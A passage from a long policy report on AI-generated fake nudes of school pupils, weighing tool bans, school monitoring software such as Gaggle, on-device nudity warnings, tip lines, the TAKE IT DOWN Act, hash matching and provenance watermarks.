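App stores, advertisers and payment processors are absent from the six layers of monitoring because they deal with tools rather than individual images. This is an advantage because an app store can remove an app without scanning private pictures or knowing how two pupils feel about each other. It also has far fewer apps to review than a messaging service has pictures.

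Suppliers sometimes advertise the harmful use openly, so an advertising platform can act before there is a victim. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post in which a supplier asked readers if they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

The Radnor app is a harder case because animating a photograph has many innocent uses, such as making a grandparent's portrait smile, and an app's description may mention only those. Rather than rely on the description, a store could test whether the app refuses to sexualise a photograph of an invented person, and require a fix if it doesn't. The 18+ label was a poor substitute for such a test. It apparently didn't stop a ninth-grader from subscribing, and adults have no right to make sexual videos of a 14-year-old either.

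### Who people ask strangers to undress

Instead of using an app, some people post a photograph on a forum and ask someone else to make such an image. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 discussion threads from one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the deepfakes, and requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

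Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research. The real change is probably smaller, because a major site in that research allowed only celebrities as targets. The new figure also depends on an AI model that classified people as celebrities or not, and was correct on 88 of 100 test images. If most of its errors went in one direction, the true share could be below half. The ratio among requests leaves more room for error.

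The non-celebrity category can also include strangers. The study counted influencers as celebrities only if they had more than 10,000 followers on one platform, so a stranger with 5,000 would be a non-celebrity. Cui and colleagues believe many users are targeting people in their own social circles. This is plausible, since users usually have little reason to choose a woman who isn't famous unless they know her, but the published shares don't measure it.

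The forum's supply of content is also hard to cut off. A small group of volunteers makes much of it, and the busiest produced 780 items. About 42% of the images came from the Stable Diffusion family of models. A ban on payments would do little, since the volunteers work for free and can run downloaded models on their own computers.

### Banning the tools

The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. It is too early to know how well the ban will work. American laws mostly take other approaches. Pennsylvania and Louisiana punish the people who make, share or possess the images, and federal removal duties apply only after somebody posts one. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several criminalise creating an image without making clear who counts as the creator. The creator could be the boy who uploads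 the photo, the company that runs the app, or the developer of the model inside it.

The police in Radnor struggled to establish what the boy had made. A ban on tools has a large advantage in such a case, because an inspector could test the app itself and authorities could then act against the supplier. They would not have to wait for a victim, seize a phone or ask a frightened girl to describe a video she had never seen.

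If a ban covers only products advertised for nudification, suppliers can change the description, and general tools such as Grok may escape. But a ban on every product capable of making a sexual deepfake could outlaw most image software. A better rule would require suppliers to take reasonable steps to prevent such images, though courts and companies would argue about what is reasonable.

The usual objection is that suppliers reappear under new names, and there is good evidence that they do. When Reddit banned a large deepfake community in 2018, many of its members moved to a dedicated website. That site closed in 2025, and the requests that Cui and colleagues studied were made in 2026.

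Ofcom has a similar problem with websites in general. It can seek a court order to disrupt a site's business only while the site is breaking the rules (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). A site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors or going offline, then return later. In this letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, suggests allowing orders in advance and making clear that they can extend to copies of a site. Fines are also hard to collect from foreign companies with no assets in Britain.

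This objection is strongest against closing tools one at a time and weaker against a rule that an app store applies to every app, because a renamed app has to pass the same test. A supplier can still move to the open web, but it then loses the store's search results and easy payments, and the trust people place in apps Apple has approved.

Small obstacles seem to matter. When X put Grok's image generation behind a paywall, the number of images fell sharply. But the boy in Radnor had paid $250, so a price won't stop everyone. Bans are likely to work best against pupils who act on impulse with whatever is on their phones, and worst against the skilled volunteers on the forum. Even if determined users found another tool, a ban that stopped only the impulsive pupils would still spare many girls.

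## School monitoring software in Lawrence, Kansas

A company with millions of users can't easily tell which of them share a classroom, but a school can. Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what pupils write and store on their school accounts. One supplier, Gaggle, tracks about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*

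The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, bought Gaggle in August 2023 for $162,000 over three years and began using it that November. Its use there is unusually well documented because student journalists investigated the software, the Associated Press obtained records of the alerts, and nine current and former students sued.

### How Gaggle works and when police get involved

Gaggle's algorithm scans school email, documents, pictures and videos at all hours, including when a pupil logs in from home. It looks for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use, bullying or nudity and sends what it finds to reviewers at the company. Gaggle says these reviewers pass on less than 3% of what the AI flags. The district's description of the system has three levels:

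- **Violations.** These are minor offences such as swearing. The software records them but alerts nobody.
- **Questionable content.** School administrators get a non-urgent alert. This level includes cyberbullying and mentions of suicide without an imminent threat.
- **Possible student situations.** Administrators get an immediate phone call, text and email. This level covers imminent threats of suicide or violence, as well as pornography that seems to show a minor.

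A fake nude of a classmate in a school account should therefore trigger an urgent call, while a mocking song should trigger a non-urgent alert at most.

Gaggle may ask the police to check on a pupil who seems to be in imminent danger if nobody at the school answers. Districts can also buy a service that notifies local authorities of imminent threats outside school hours. Gaggle's competitors work differently. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, but only six had human reviewers, and two said their own staff could contact the police.

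Schools can also contact the police themselves, and state law sometimes requires it. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing "all the Mexico's" on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

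### How many of the alerts were false alarms

Several counts from Lawrence are public, and they cover different periods:

| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks, from 20 November 2023 | Items that Gaggle detected | 408 |
| The same | Alerts to staff | 188, of which 9 were urgent |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Items scanned | More than 11 million |
| The same | Imminent threats that Gaggle reported | 31 |
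| A later count covering ten months | Alerts to staff | More than 1,200 |
| The same | Alerts that school officials judged to be non-issues | Almost two-thirds |

The last two figures come from the Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. They imply that a little over a third of the alerts were correct. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

Gaggle's false-positive rate was nevertheless very low. If it kept scanning at the same pace, it scanned about 22 million items in ten months, and some 800 false alarms would be about one in 27,000. Most alerts were still wrong because real emergencies are rare. The district's previous filter was far worse, producing 546,572 keyword detections in the weeks when Gaggle produced 408, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

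None of these figures measures Gaggle's recall, because nobody counted the emergencies it missed. The officials' verdicts are also only a rough standard, since a frightened pupil may have told an administrator that everything was fine.

The best-known mistake happened within days of the launch. Administrators called in almost an entire class of photography students because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. The Budget, the high school's student newspaper, reported that all of them denied their pictures contained any. One girl's flagged pictures showed two students' shoulders. She had to describe every photograph aloud because Gaggle had deleted the files and even the administrators couldn't see them. Some students worked out what was missing by comparing their accounts with their own backups, and they waited months to get the work back.

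On 1 December 2023, after Gaggle flagged an email, Free State High School locked down for about eight minutes while staff interviewed students. There was no threat, but the district said the system had "worked as intended", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district's new AI-based threat detection system triggers brief lockdown*. The software also flagged a student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

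### The district's evidence that it prevented harm

Preventing a suicide matters far more than avoiding a false alarm about an essay. Anthony Lewis, then the superintendent, said within weeks of the launch that some alerts had probably saved lives. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024) reports that the district had counted the 31 imminent threats by April 2024. Officials later spoke of dozens. Even if only one of those pupils would otherwise have died, many parents would gladly accept 800 false alarms.

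But a count of threats doesn't show how many the software averted. Some of the pupils involved may already have been talking to a counsellor, and others might never have acted. In 2024, Budington asked the district for any audits of whether the software worked or was biased (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). The district had none and sent a summary of its alerts instead.

Gaggle's reply to the same request cited a survey in which school staff credited such software with preventing a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years. This can't be literally true. About 10 in 100,000 American teenagers die by suicide each year, which is 0.04 deaths per 200 students over two years, so the software would have had to prevent about 25 times as many suicides as normally occur. The staff were probably counting students they had worried about and helped, which is valuable but not the same as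 preventing a suicide.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence. There is little sign that it stops bullying either. In Owasso, Oklahoma, Gaggle sent the schools close to 1,000 alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. That school year, a student died by suicide after relentless bullying from classmates. A federal investigation found that the district had responded to some families' reports of sexual harassment with "deliberate indifference".

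### What became of the lawsuit

The Lawrence school district exempted its student journalists from the scans in April 2024, after they argued that administrators could read their notes and sources. That July, the school board voted six to one to renew the software contract. In August 2025, nine students sued, claiming that the district was searching everyone's files without suspicion and violating their rights to free speech and privacy.

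The district then tried to have part of the case dismissed because it no longer used Gaggle. It had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote, and the filing did not mention the replacement. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reports that the switch saved about $35,000 a year and that the new product appears to have no human reviewers. If so, district staff must do the sorting that Gaggle's reviewers did. Staff know the pupils better than outside reviewers do, but they also have to keep working with them.

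In spring 2026 the judge let the constitutional claims against the district continue and ruled that changing supplier didn't end the dispute. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, she dismissed the claims against the school board and two administrators, and also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them. In July she ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for mishandling the students' requests for public records. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reported that the case was ongoing and that the court had not yet ruled on whether the scanning is constitutional.

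The district argues that students can't expect privacy on accounts the school owns, and that federal law permits and may require the monitoring. It also says it didn't restrict anyone's speech, because students could use Microsoft 365, which the school provides and doesn't monitor (the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*). That argument may help in court, but it weakens the safety case for monitoring, since a student who wanted to bully somebody could use Microsoft 365 too.

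### The phones and apps that the software doesn't cover

Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a Q&A page for parents, states that Gaggle doesn't monitor personal phones, texts or social media accounts. Most of the images in the school cases spread through these channels. The boys in Lancaster used Discord, and the girls in Thibodaux named Snapchat as the app involved. In another case, for which 404 Media obtained the police report, students posted fake nudes on Snapchat or showed them to others at the lunch table.

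The boy in Radnor used Snapchat on a school-issued device, but Gaggle, as Lawrence described it, would probably still have missed that conversation. Some competitors offer broader monitoring. Five of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined said they monitored all social media activity, though only one covered smartphone apps.

The software already collects more than schools can keep safe, and demanding access to pupils' own phones would add to it. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that included names and had no password protection. In them, at least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board dropped Gaggle after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

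Victims may also stop writing to the adults they trust. The Lawrence students allege that Gaggle often intercepted requests for help before they reached a teacher or counsellor. An administrator might learn of the problem sooner this way, but a girl who has chosen one person to tell about a fake nude may not want the principal to read her message first.

### Detecting nudity on the phone itself

A phone can check a picture for nudity without sending it anywhere or telling anyone else. Apple's Communication Safety feature runs a classifier on a child's device. If a picture in Messages seems to contain nudity, the phone blurs it, warns the child and offers advice, though the child can usually still choose to look. It gives a similar warning before the child sends such a picture. Google has a comparable feature in its Messages app, and Meta has one in Instagram's direct messages.

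The classifier can work on both new fakes and real nudes, and its mistakes do little harm. If Lawrence's photography students had received a warning on their own screens, they could have dismissed it with a tap and kept their pictures.

The most relevant evidence on warnings comes from Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025), which reports that people warned when they tried to forward a suspected nude decided against it about 45% of the time. This is encouraging because forwarding is how one boy's picture reaches a whole class. But Meta had no comparison group, so some of those people might have changed their minds without the warning. Others might have sent the picture through another app. The figure also covers all users and all nudes, and a boy who wants to impress his friends may be harder to deter.

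Britain wants to go further by having Apple and Google block nudity on children's phones and tablets. On 8 June 2026 the government gave the companies three months to do so, and threatened fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives, according to Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026). On 8 September the government told Parliament that the companies' offers fell short and that it would legislate. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts object to scanning on the device.

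Unlike a warning inside a messaging app, a block across the whole phone could have helped on the bus in Thibodaux. But users can dismiss a mistaken warning with a tap, while under the British plan only those who prove they are adults could switch off the block. A 16-year-old photographer could not override a mistaken block on a picture of shoulders, and a victim might be unable to save the fake as evidence.

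The government's main statistic also concerns a somewhat different problem. The Record quotes its claim that more than 90% of child sexual abuse reports in 2024 featured content that children had made of themselves. Blocking the camera could prevent many of those pictures, but a boy needs only an ordinary photograph of a clothed girl to make a fake nude, and he could do it on a laptop. A nudity detector would not catch an invented confession or a cloned voice, and quite possibly would not catch the bikini videos that the boy in Radnor reportedly admitted making.

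### Tip lines and trained bystanders

Pupils can report things that no software covers, such as what somebody showed them at lunch. *Firearm-Related Tips in a Statewide School Anonymous Reporting System* (Thulin et al., 2024) examines more than 18,000 tips that one American state's system received over four years, about a tenth of which concerned firearms. The programme credited tips with 1,039 mental health interventions, 109 rescues from an imminent suicide crisis and the prevention of 38 acts of school violence. These numbers provide little information about humiliation, and they have the same weakness as Lawrence's 31 threats, since nobody knows what would have happened without the tips.

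Whether a tip line helps depends partly on who answers it. The Kansas State Department of Education's *School Safety Phone Numbers* describes a 24-hour hotline where students can anonymously report impending school violence to Highway Patrol dispatchers. A girl who wants to report a fake nude might reasonably think the hotline isn't meant for her. In Lancaster, even after the Safe2Say tip reached the school, the boys carried on for months.

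Bystander programmes have better evidence because researchers have compared them with control groups. *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Bullying Prevention Programs' Effects on Bystander Intervention Behavior* (Polanin, Espelage and Pigott, 2012) combined results from 12 programmes and 12,874 students. Trained students intervened more, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The effect was 0.43 in high schools and 0.14 among younger pupils.

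More intervention doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims, so a trial of KiVa, a Finnish programme that teaches whole classes to support victims, is more informative. *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa) in UK primary schools* (Bowes et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 118 schools to KiVa or their usual practice and analysed results from 11,111 children. A year later, 17.7% of the KiVa pupils said they were being bullied, compared with 20.7% of the others. After adjustment, the KiVa pupils' odds of reporting being bullied were 13% lower. The programme cost about £21 more per pupil than usual practice in its first year and under £2 in later years.

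That is a modest improvement, and the children were aged 7 to 11, so the trial doesn't show that KiVa would stop a 14-year-old from sharing a fake nude. But unlike the evidence for Gaggle, the trial measured whether fewer children were bullied.

### Choosing between them

| | Scanning school accounts | Detecting nudity on the phone | Tip lines and trained bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | School email, files and searches | Nude images in the apps or devices included | Anything a pupil sees or hears and is willing to report |
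| Known errors | Almost two-thirds of Lawrence's alerts were non-issues; misses are unknown | Little public evidence on error rates | False or malicious tips, and silence when nobody reports |
| Who learns of it | Company reviewers or school staff, and sometimes parents or police | Only the person using the phone | Whoever answers the tip, then the school or police |
| Cost in privacy and trust | High, because the software scans every pupil's writing | Low for a warning, higher for a block that a child can't override | Mostly limited to the people in the report, who may be innocent |

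For small-group harm, scanning school accounts looks like the worst trade-off of the three. It exposes every pupil's private writing but mostly doesn't cover the apps where the images circulate. The case for scanning is much stronger for preventing suicide, since a pupil in despair may well write about it in a school document.

Phone warnings and reporting by pupils complement each other better. A warning might stop an impulsive boy from forwarding a picture, but no adult learns of it, so the girl gets no help. A pupil's report can get her help if somebody acts on it.

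Acting on a student's report takes staff time, which monitoring software also uses. Vancouver's three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor. The girls in Thibodaux went to a counsellor before school started, and an extra adult free to spend that day on their report might have kept the 13-year-old off the bus.

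## The Take It Down Act and the matching of known images

A school can discipline a boy and call his parents, but it can't delete a picture from Discord or Snapchat. Since May 2026, a girl in the United States has been able to demand that the platform delete it, under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

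### What the Act makes a crime

The Act covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", its term for realistic fakes made with AI or other software. For fakes, the rules depend on the victim's age:

| | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| When publishing the fake is a crime | She didn't consent, hadn't willingly shown the same thing in public or commercially, and the content isn't a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have meant to harm her or actually harmed her | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse or gratify somebody's sexual desire |
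| Maximum sentence for publishing it | Two years | Three years |
| Maximum sentence for threatening to publish it | 18 months | 30 months |

A boy who shares a fake nude to make his friends laugh at a classmate probably meets the Act's condition for images of minors. But making or keeping the image isn't a crime under the Act. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so it's unclear whether sending a picture to one friend counts.

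Unlike Louisiana's possession offence, the Act explicitly exempts anyone who passes on an image to help the person shown, which should cover a pupil who sends it to a teacher. But the Act leaves images that qualify as child pornography to older federal law, so the exemption may not protect a pupil who passes on the most explicit images.

A fake is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture. The test depends on how the image looks, so a realistic fake nude should count even if everybody in the class knows an app made it. The Act therefore covers some depiction harm as well as deception harm. But a crude fake, such as a girl's face on an obviously drawn body, might not count, even though her classmates would recognise her and could still laugh at her.

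### What platforms have to remove

A removal request must be in writing and include:

- the signature of the person shown, or of somebody she has authorised to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

A parent could therefore file the request for a child, and a school counsellor probably could too if the family authorised it. The Act doesn't require proof of identity.

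The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act doesn't specify whether a screenshot or a cropped version is identical. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that the law's ambiguities give companies wide latitude in deciding what counts as compliance.

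The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry content from their users, and to any service that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images. Email, internet providers and sites that mainly offer their own material are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, counts messaging and gaming services as covered. In its guidance, the FTC also urges companies to make removal requests easy for people who have no account, such as a girl whose classmates are sharing her picture on an app she doesn't use. A school's own file-sharing system may not be covered, since it doesn't serve the public.

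The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, which limits the term to nudity and sexual content. That definition probably excludes the videos of girls dancing in bikinis that the boy in Radnor reportedly admitted making. It probably also excludes a song about a boy's stammer, an invented confession, and the picture of a girl with a baby that only her class understands. The Act covers only visual images, so it excludes faked voice recordings, even sexual ones, and wouldn't have helped the principal at Pikesville.

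### What the FTC has done so far

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. A platform that breaks it can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The week before, the agency's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Discord, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore them.

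That month the FTC also threatened 12 nudification websites with legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its warning letter, the FTC tells each supplier that its site appears to be a covered platform. This is a bold reading of a law about removing published images. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Act covers only the channels that distribute images, and it is hard to describe a tool as such a channel if it returns a fake nude only to the person who ordered it. Even if the FTC is right, a removal form on such a site would be little help to a girl who doesn't know which tool her classmate used.

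The FTC wrote in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was investigating violations. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose removal requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act yet, but investigations often take longer than six months, so the lack of lawsuits tells us little about whether platforms comply.

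### Tests of the reporting forms

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms in the week before the deadline. Reporters found a way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. Several forms were hard to find or required an account. Snapchat's app offered the option "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which a girl might not choose if she had never taken any.

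The check established only that the forms existed. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) examined what happens after a victim files a report. They worked through the reporting process on seven services between February and May 2026, mostly before the duty took effect. None of the services gave a clear timeline for a decision. TikTok and X said they would hide a reported image from the person who reported it, but other users could still see it during the review.

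That arrangement could be especially cruel in a school. A girl who reports a picture and no longer sees it may think it is gone while thirty of her classmates can still open it.

### Copyright complaints on X before the law

The best test of whether a platform removes images predates the law. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-made nudes of people who don't exist to X. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

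*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity in three weeks. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Even if X normally removed one in ten images reported as non-consensual nudity, there would be only a 7% chance that it removed none of the 25.

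The lead researcher, Li Qiwei, concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. This is the most natural explanation, since copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act on complaints. It is also a good sign for the Take It Down Act, which puts legal pressure behind reports of non-consensual intimate images. Copyright claims were never a good substitute for most pupils, because the copyright in a yearbook photo usually belongs to the photographer or the school, and the girl pictured didn't make the fake.

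But legal pressure doesn't always get images removed quickly. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied copyright complaints about intimate images across many web hosts and found that only 4% of the reported addresses came down within 48 hours. For non-commercial images, the sites that victims reported most often were small. A small site may have no staff to answer requests, and its operators may doubt that the FTC will ever notice it.

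Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on X since the duty took effect. X now has a reporting option that names the Act, so researchers could use it to repeat the experiment and see whether X removes the images within 48 hours.

### How image matching works

After a platform removes an image, anyone with a copy can upload it again. To prevent this, the FTC recommends that platforms use hashes and share them through StopNCII for images of adults and Take It Down for images of minors. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs Take It Down, which shares the Act's name but is a separate service that platforms join voluntarily.

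A victim can also use these services herself, without waiting for a platform to remove anything:

1. She selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and software there computes its perceptual hash.
2. The device sends the hash to the service. The picture stays with her.
3. The service shares the hash with the companies that take part.
4. Each company computes hashes of the pictures its users upload and compares them with the list.
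5. If two hashes are close enough, the company can review or block the picture under its own rules.

A simplified hash shows why this works. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every other square. This produces 64 digits, far too few to reconstruct the picture. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A company could therefore treat two pictures as the same if five or fewer digits differ.

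If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were random, two pictures would match by accident about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. An app that checks 100 million pictures a day against a list of one million hashes makes 100 trillion comparisons, so it would get about 45 accidental matches a day. Real pictures aren't random, which makes accidental matches more likely, but companies can use longer hashes to make them rarer. By comparison, the example classifier for Thibodaux would wrongly flag about 100,000 pictures a day on an app of this size.

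Matching therefore burdens innocent users very little, but each new fake of the same girl needs its own hash. The victim, or someone willing to help her, must also have a copy of each picture to submit. The girls in Thibodaux had no copies, and anyone who saved one for them could now be committing a crime in Louisiana.

Matching also works only where companies take part. Harlan and colleagues list Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X as partners of StopNCII. Even on those services, a company's servers can't check pictures in end-to-end encrypted messages against known images, because only the sender and the recipient can read the messages. Instagram decided in 2026 to remove this encryption from its messages. That will let it find and remove more abusive images, but every other user will lose some privacy.

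### The 48 hours in a school

For the removal duty to help a pupil, she has to know about the image and be able to tell the platform where it is. The service also has to be covered, and the image has to be there still. The case in Thibodaux happened nine months before the duty took effect, but we can ask what would have changed if it had already been in force:

| Time | What happened | Whether the duty could have helped |
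|---|---|---|
| 26 August, about 7 a.m. | The girls reported images they had only heard about | No, because they couldn't tell a platform where to look |
| Morning to 2 p.m. | The deputy searched social media and found nothing | No, for the same reason |
| About 2:15 p.m. | A girl said a boy was showing an image on the bus | No, because a platform can't remove a picture from a boy's phone |
| 28 August, about 7 a.m. | The deadline, if the girls had somehow sent a valid request two days earlier | The fight on the bus was almost 41 hours earlier |

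If the pictures were in disappearing Snapchat messages, the platform might have had nothing left to remove by the time it read the request.

The removal duty would have fit the Lancaster case better. An image that one of the boys sent to a Discord chat room of other students could have stayed there for months. A student in the room could have shown the girl the post, and her parents could have asked Discord to remove it. Its removal wouldn't have deleted any copies on other students' phones, or the hundreds of images in the boys' private conversation, which nobody else knew about.

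A 48-hour deadline also does less for a small group than for a public website. Suppose a boy posts a picture in a chat of thirty classmates, and every four hours half of those who haven't seen it open the chat. Fifteen have seen it after four hours, about 28 after sixteen, and practically everybody by the deadline. On a public website new viewers keep arriving, so removing the picture on the third day still prevents most of the viewing.

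Removing the picture from the class chat still helps, because it becomes harder to view again or forward to another school. Removal may also reassure families like those in Lancaster, who fear that an image will resurface years later. But the girl has to face her classmates the next morning, and for that she needs help from an adult at school rather than a platform.

### The dispute over wrongful removals

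Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms have little time to check a request and risk a large fine if they leave an image up. The Act protects them from being sued if they wrongly remove one in good faith.

Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a reported picture is a non-consensual intimate image. If the FTC penalized every violation, leaving the picture up would cost the platform $531 on average, while removing a stranger's harmless picture would cost it almost nothing. The FTC can't penalize every violation, but the platform would still have little reason to keep the picture.

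Pfefferkorn worries that people will use false takedown requests against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech the administration dislikes. President Trump has told Congress that he intends to use the law for himself, saying that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. Pfefferkorn also expects the government to enforce the law less strictly against companies close to it, particularly X.

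The Act's text offers some protection against this. The duty covers only intimate images, so a platform can lawfully refuse a request to remove a critical article or an ordinary photograph of a politician. The platform is also shielded from lawsuits only if the circumstances made it apparent that somebody had published an intimate image unlawfully. But a user whose picture disappears may never find out why, and few people would sue over one picture.

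Harlan and colleagues argue that a platform should remove an image once the person reporting it attests that it shows her without her consent, then check the report and restore the image if she was wrong. They reason that leaving a real case online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful image. They also want a strong appeal process, which the Act doesn't require.

People who work with victims don't all dismiss the objection. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, has itself warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". (One of the three authors of *Mapping the Burden* has advised both this group and StopNCII.)

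When a picture appears to show a naked 14-year-old, it is clearly right to remove it before checking the request. If the request was false, hardly anybody loses anything of value. The argument is weaker for a satirical picture of a politician in the week before an election, because restoring it after the vote doesn't undo the damage. The Act could handle both cases better if it kept the 48-hour removal deadline and added a quick appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests.

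An appeal would help in schools too. A pupil could falsely sign a request to remove a classmate's swimming photos. The photos aren't intimate images under the Act, but a hurried reviewer or an automated system might remove them anyway. The removal process would then have harmed someone it was meant to protect, and she would have no right to have her pictures restored.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often either kind of mistake happens, since the Act doesn't require them to publish figures. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to cover the Act in the transparency reports many already issue. The most useful figures would be how many requests each platform receives, how many it grants within 48 hours, and how many pictures it later restores.

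## Provenance records and watermarks tested on the school cases

The Take It Down Act helps only after somebody has found an image and reported it. AI companies can act earlier by adding provenance records and watermarks to everything their tools make, so that software can later recognise it as AI-made. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing how, when and with what tool it was made or edited. A watermark is a signal the tool places in the picture or sound itself. Neither prevents anyone from making or sharing a fake, so they can help a victim only by changing what other people know about the fake.

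### How a provenance record works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that follows the standard creates a record in three steps:

1. It writes down facts about the picture, for example that an AI model made it and which earlier files went into it.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the record. Unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if a single pixel changes.
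3. It signs the record with a secret key. The key normally belongs to the company behind the program or camera, so the signature doesn't name the person who used it.

A viewer's software then checks the signature with the matching public key, looks for the signer on a list of trusted companies, and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. The viewer still has to trust that what the signer recorded is true.

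If somebody crops the picture in an app that supports the standard, the app adds a second signed record that points back to the first. Many other apps make a smaller copy without the record, and a screenshot is a new file that never had one. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image* that apps often strip such data by accident. The standard partly allows for this, because a watermark in the picture can help software find a copy of the lost record in a database.

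Without that, software can't distinguish a fake that has lost its record from a photograph taken on a ten-year-old phone, so a missing record proves nothing. A pupil's genuine recording of a teacher's misconduct may also lack one, if the pupil's phone doesn't sign files.

### How a watermark works

SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-made images, video, audio and text. For images, it uses two neural networks. An encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small for people to see, and a decoder scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark.

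Google trained the encoder and decoder together. It edited marked and unmarked pictures in common ways, such as cropping, compressing, rotating or adding text, and the decoder had to identify which ones were marked. The encoder had to keep its changes invisible, which limits how much editing the mark can survive. A mark that carries less information is easier to read.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the watermark signal in audio is in the sound's frequencies. Because a watermark is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot or a new copy that would remove the provenance record. Heavy editing can still damage it, and a determined person may be able to remove or forge it. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible.

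### Missed marks and false alarms

The decoder only produces a score, so somebody has to choose how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues describe a way to do this by comparing the score with those of pictures that are known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

Suppose a company tests 9,999 unmarked pictures and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the company accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it reports a mark. If it accepts only 0.01%, it doesn't report one, and it will generally miss more real marks. The company can make a similar comparison with marked pictures, and the detector can decline to answer if the score doesn't clearly fit either group.

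SynthID's detector is very good at finding the watermark in pictures that contain it. Google tested a version that it supplies to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.02% of marks on average and 0.28% under the harshest changes, where the next best system missed about 17%.

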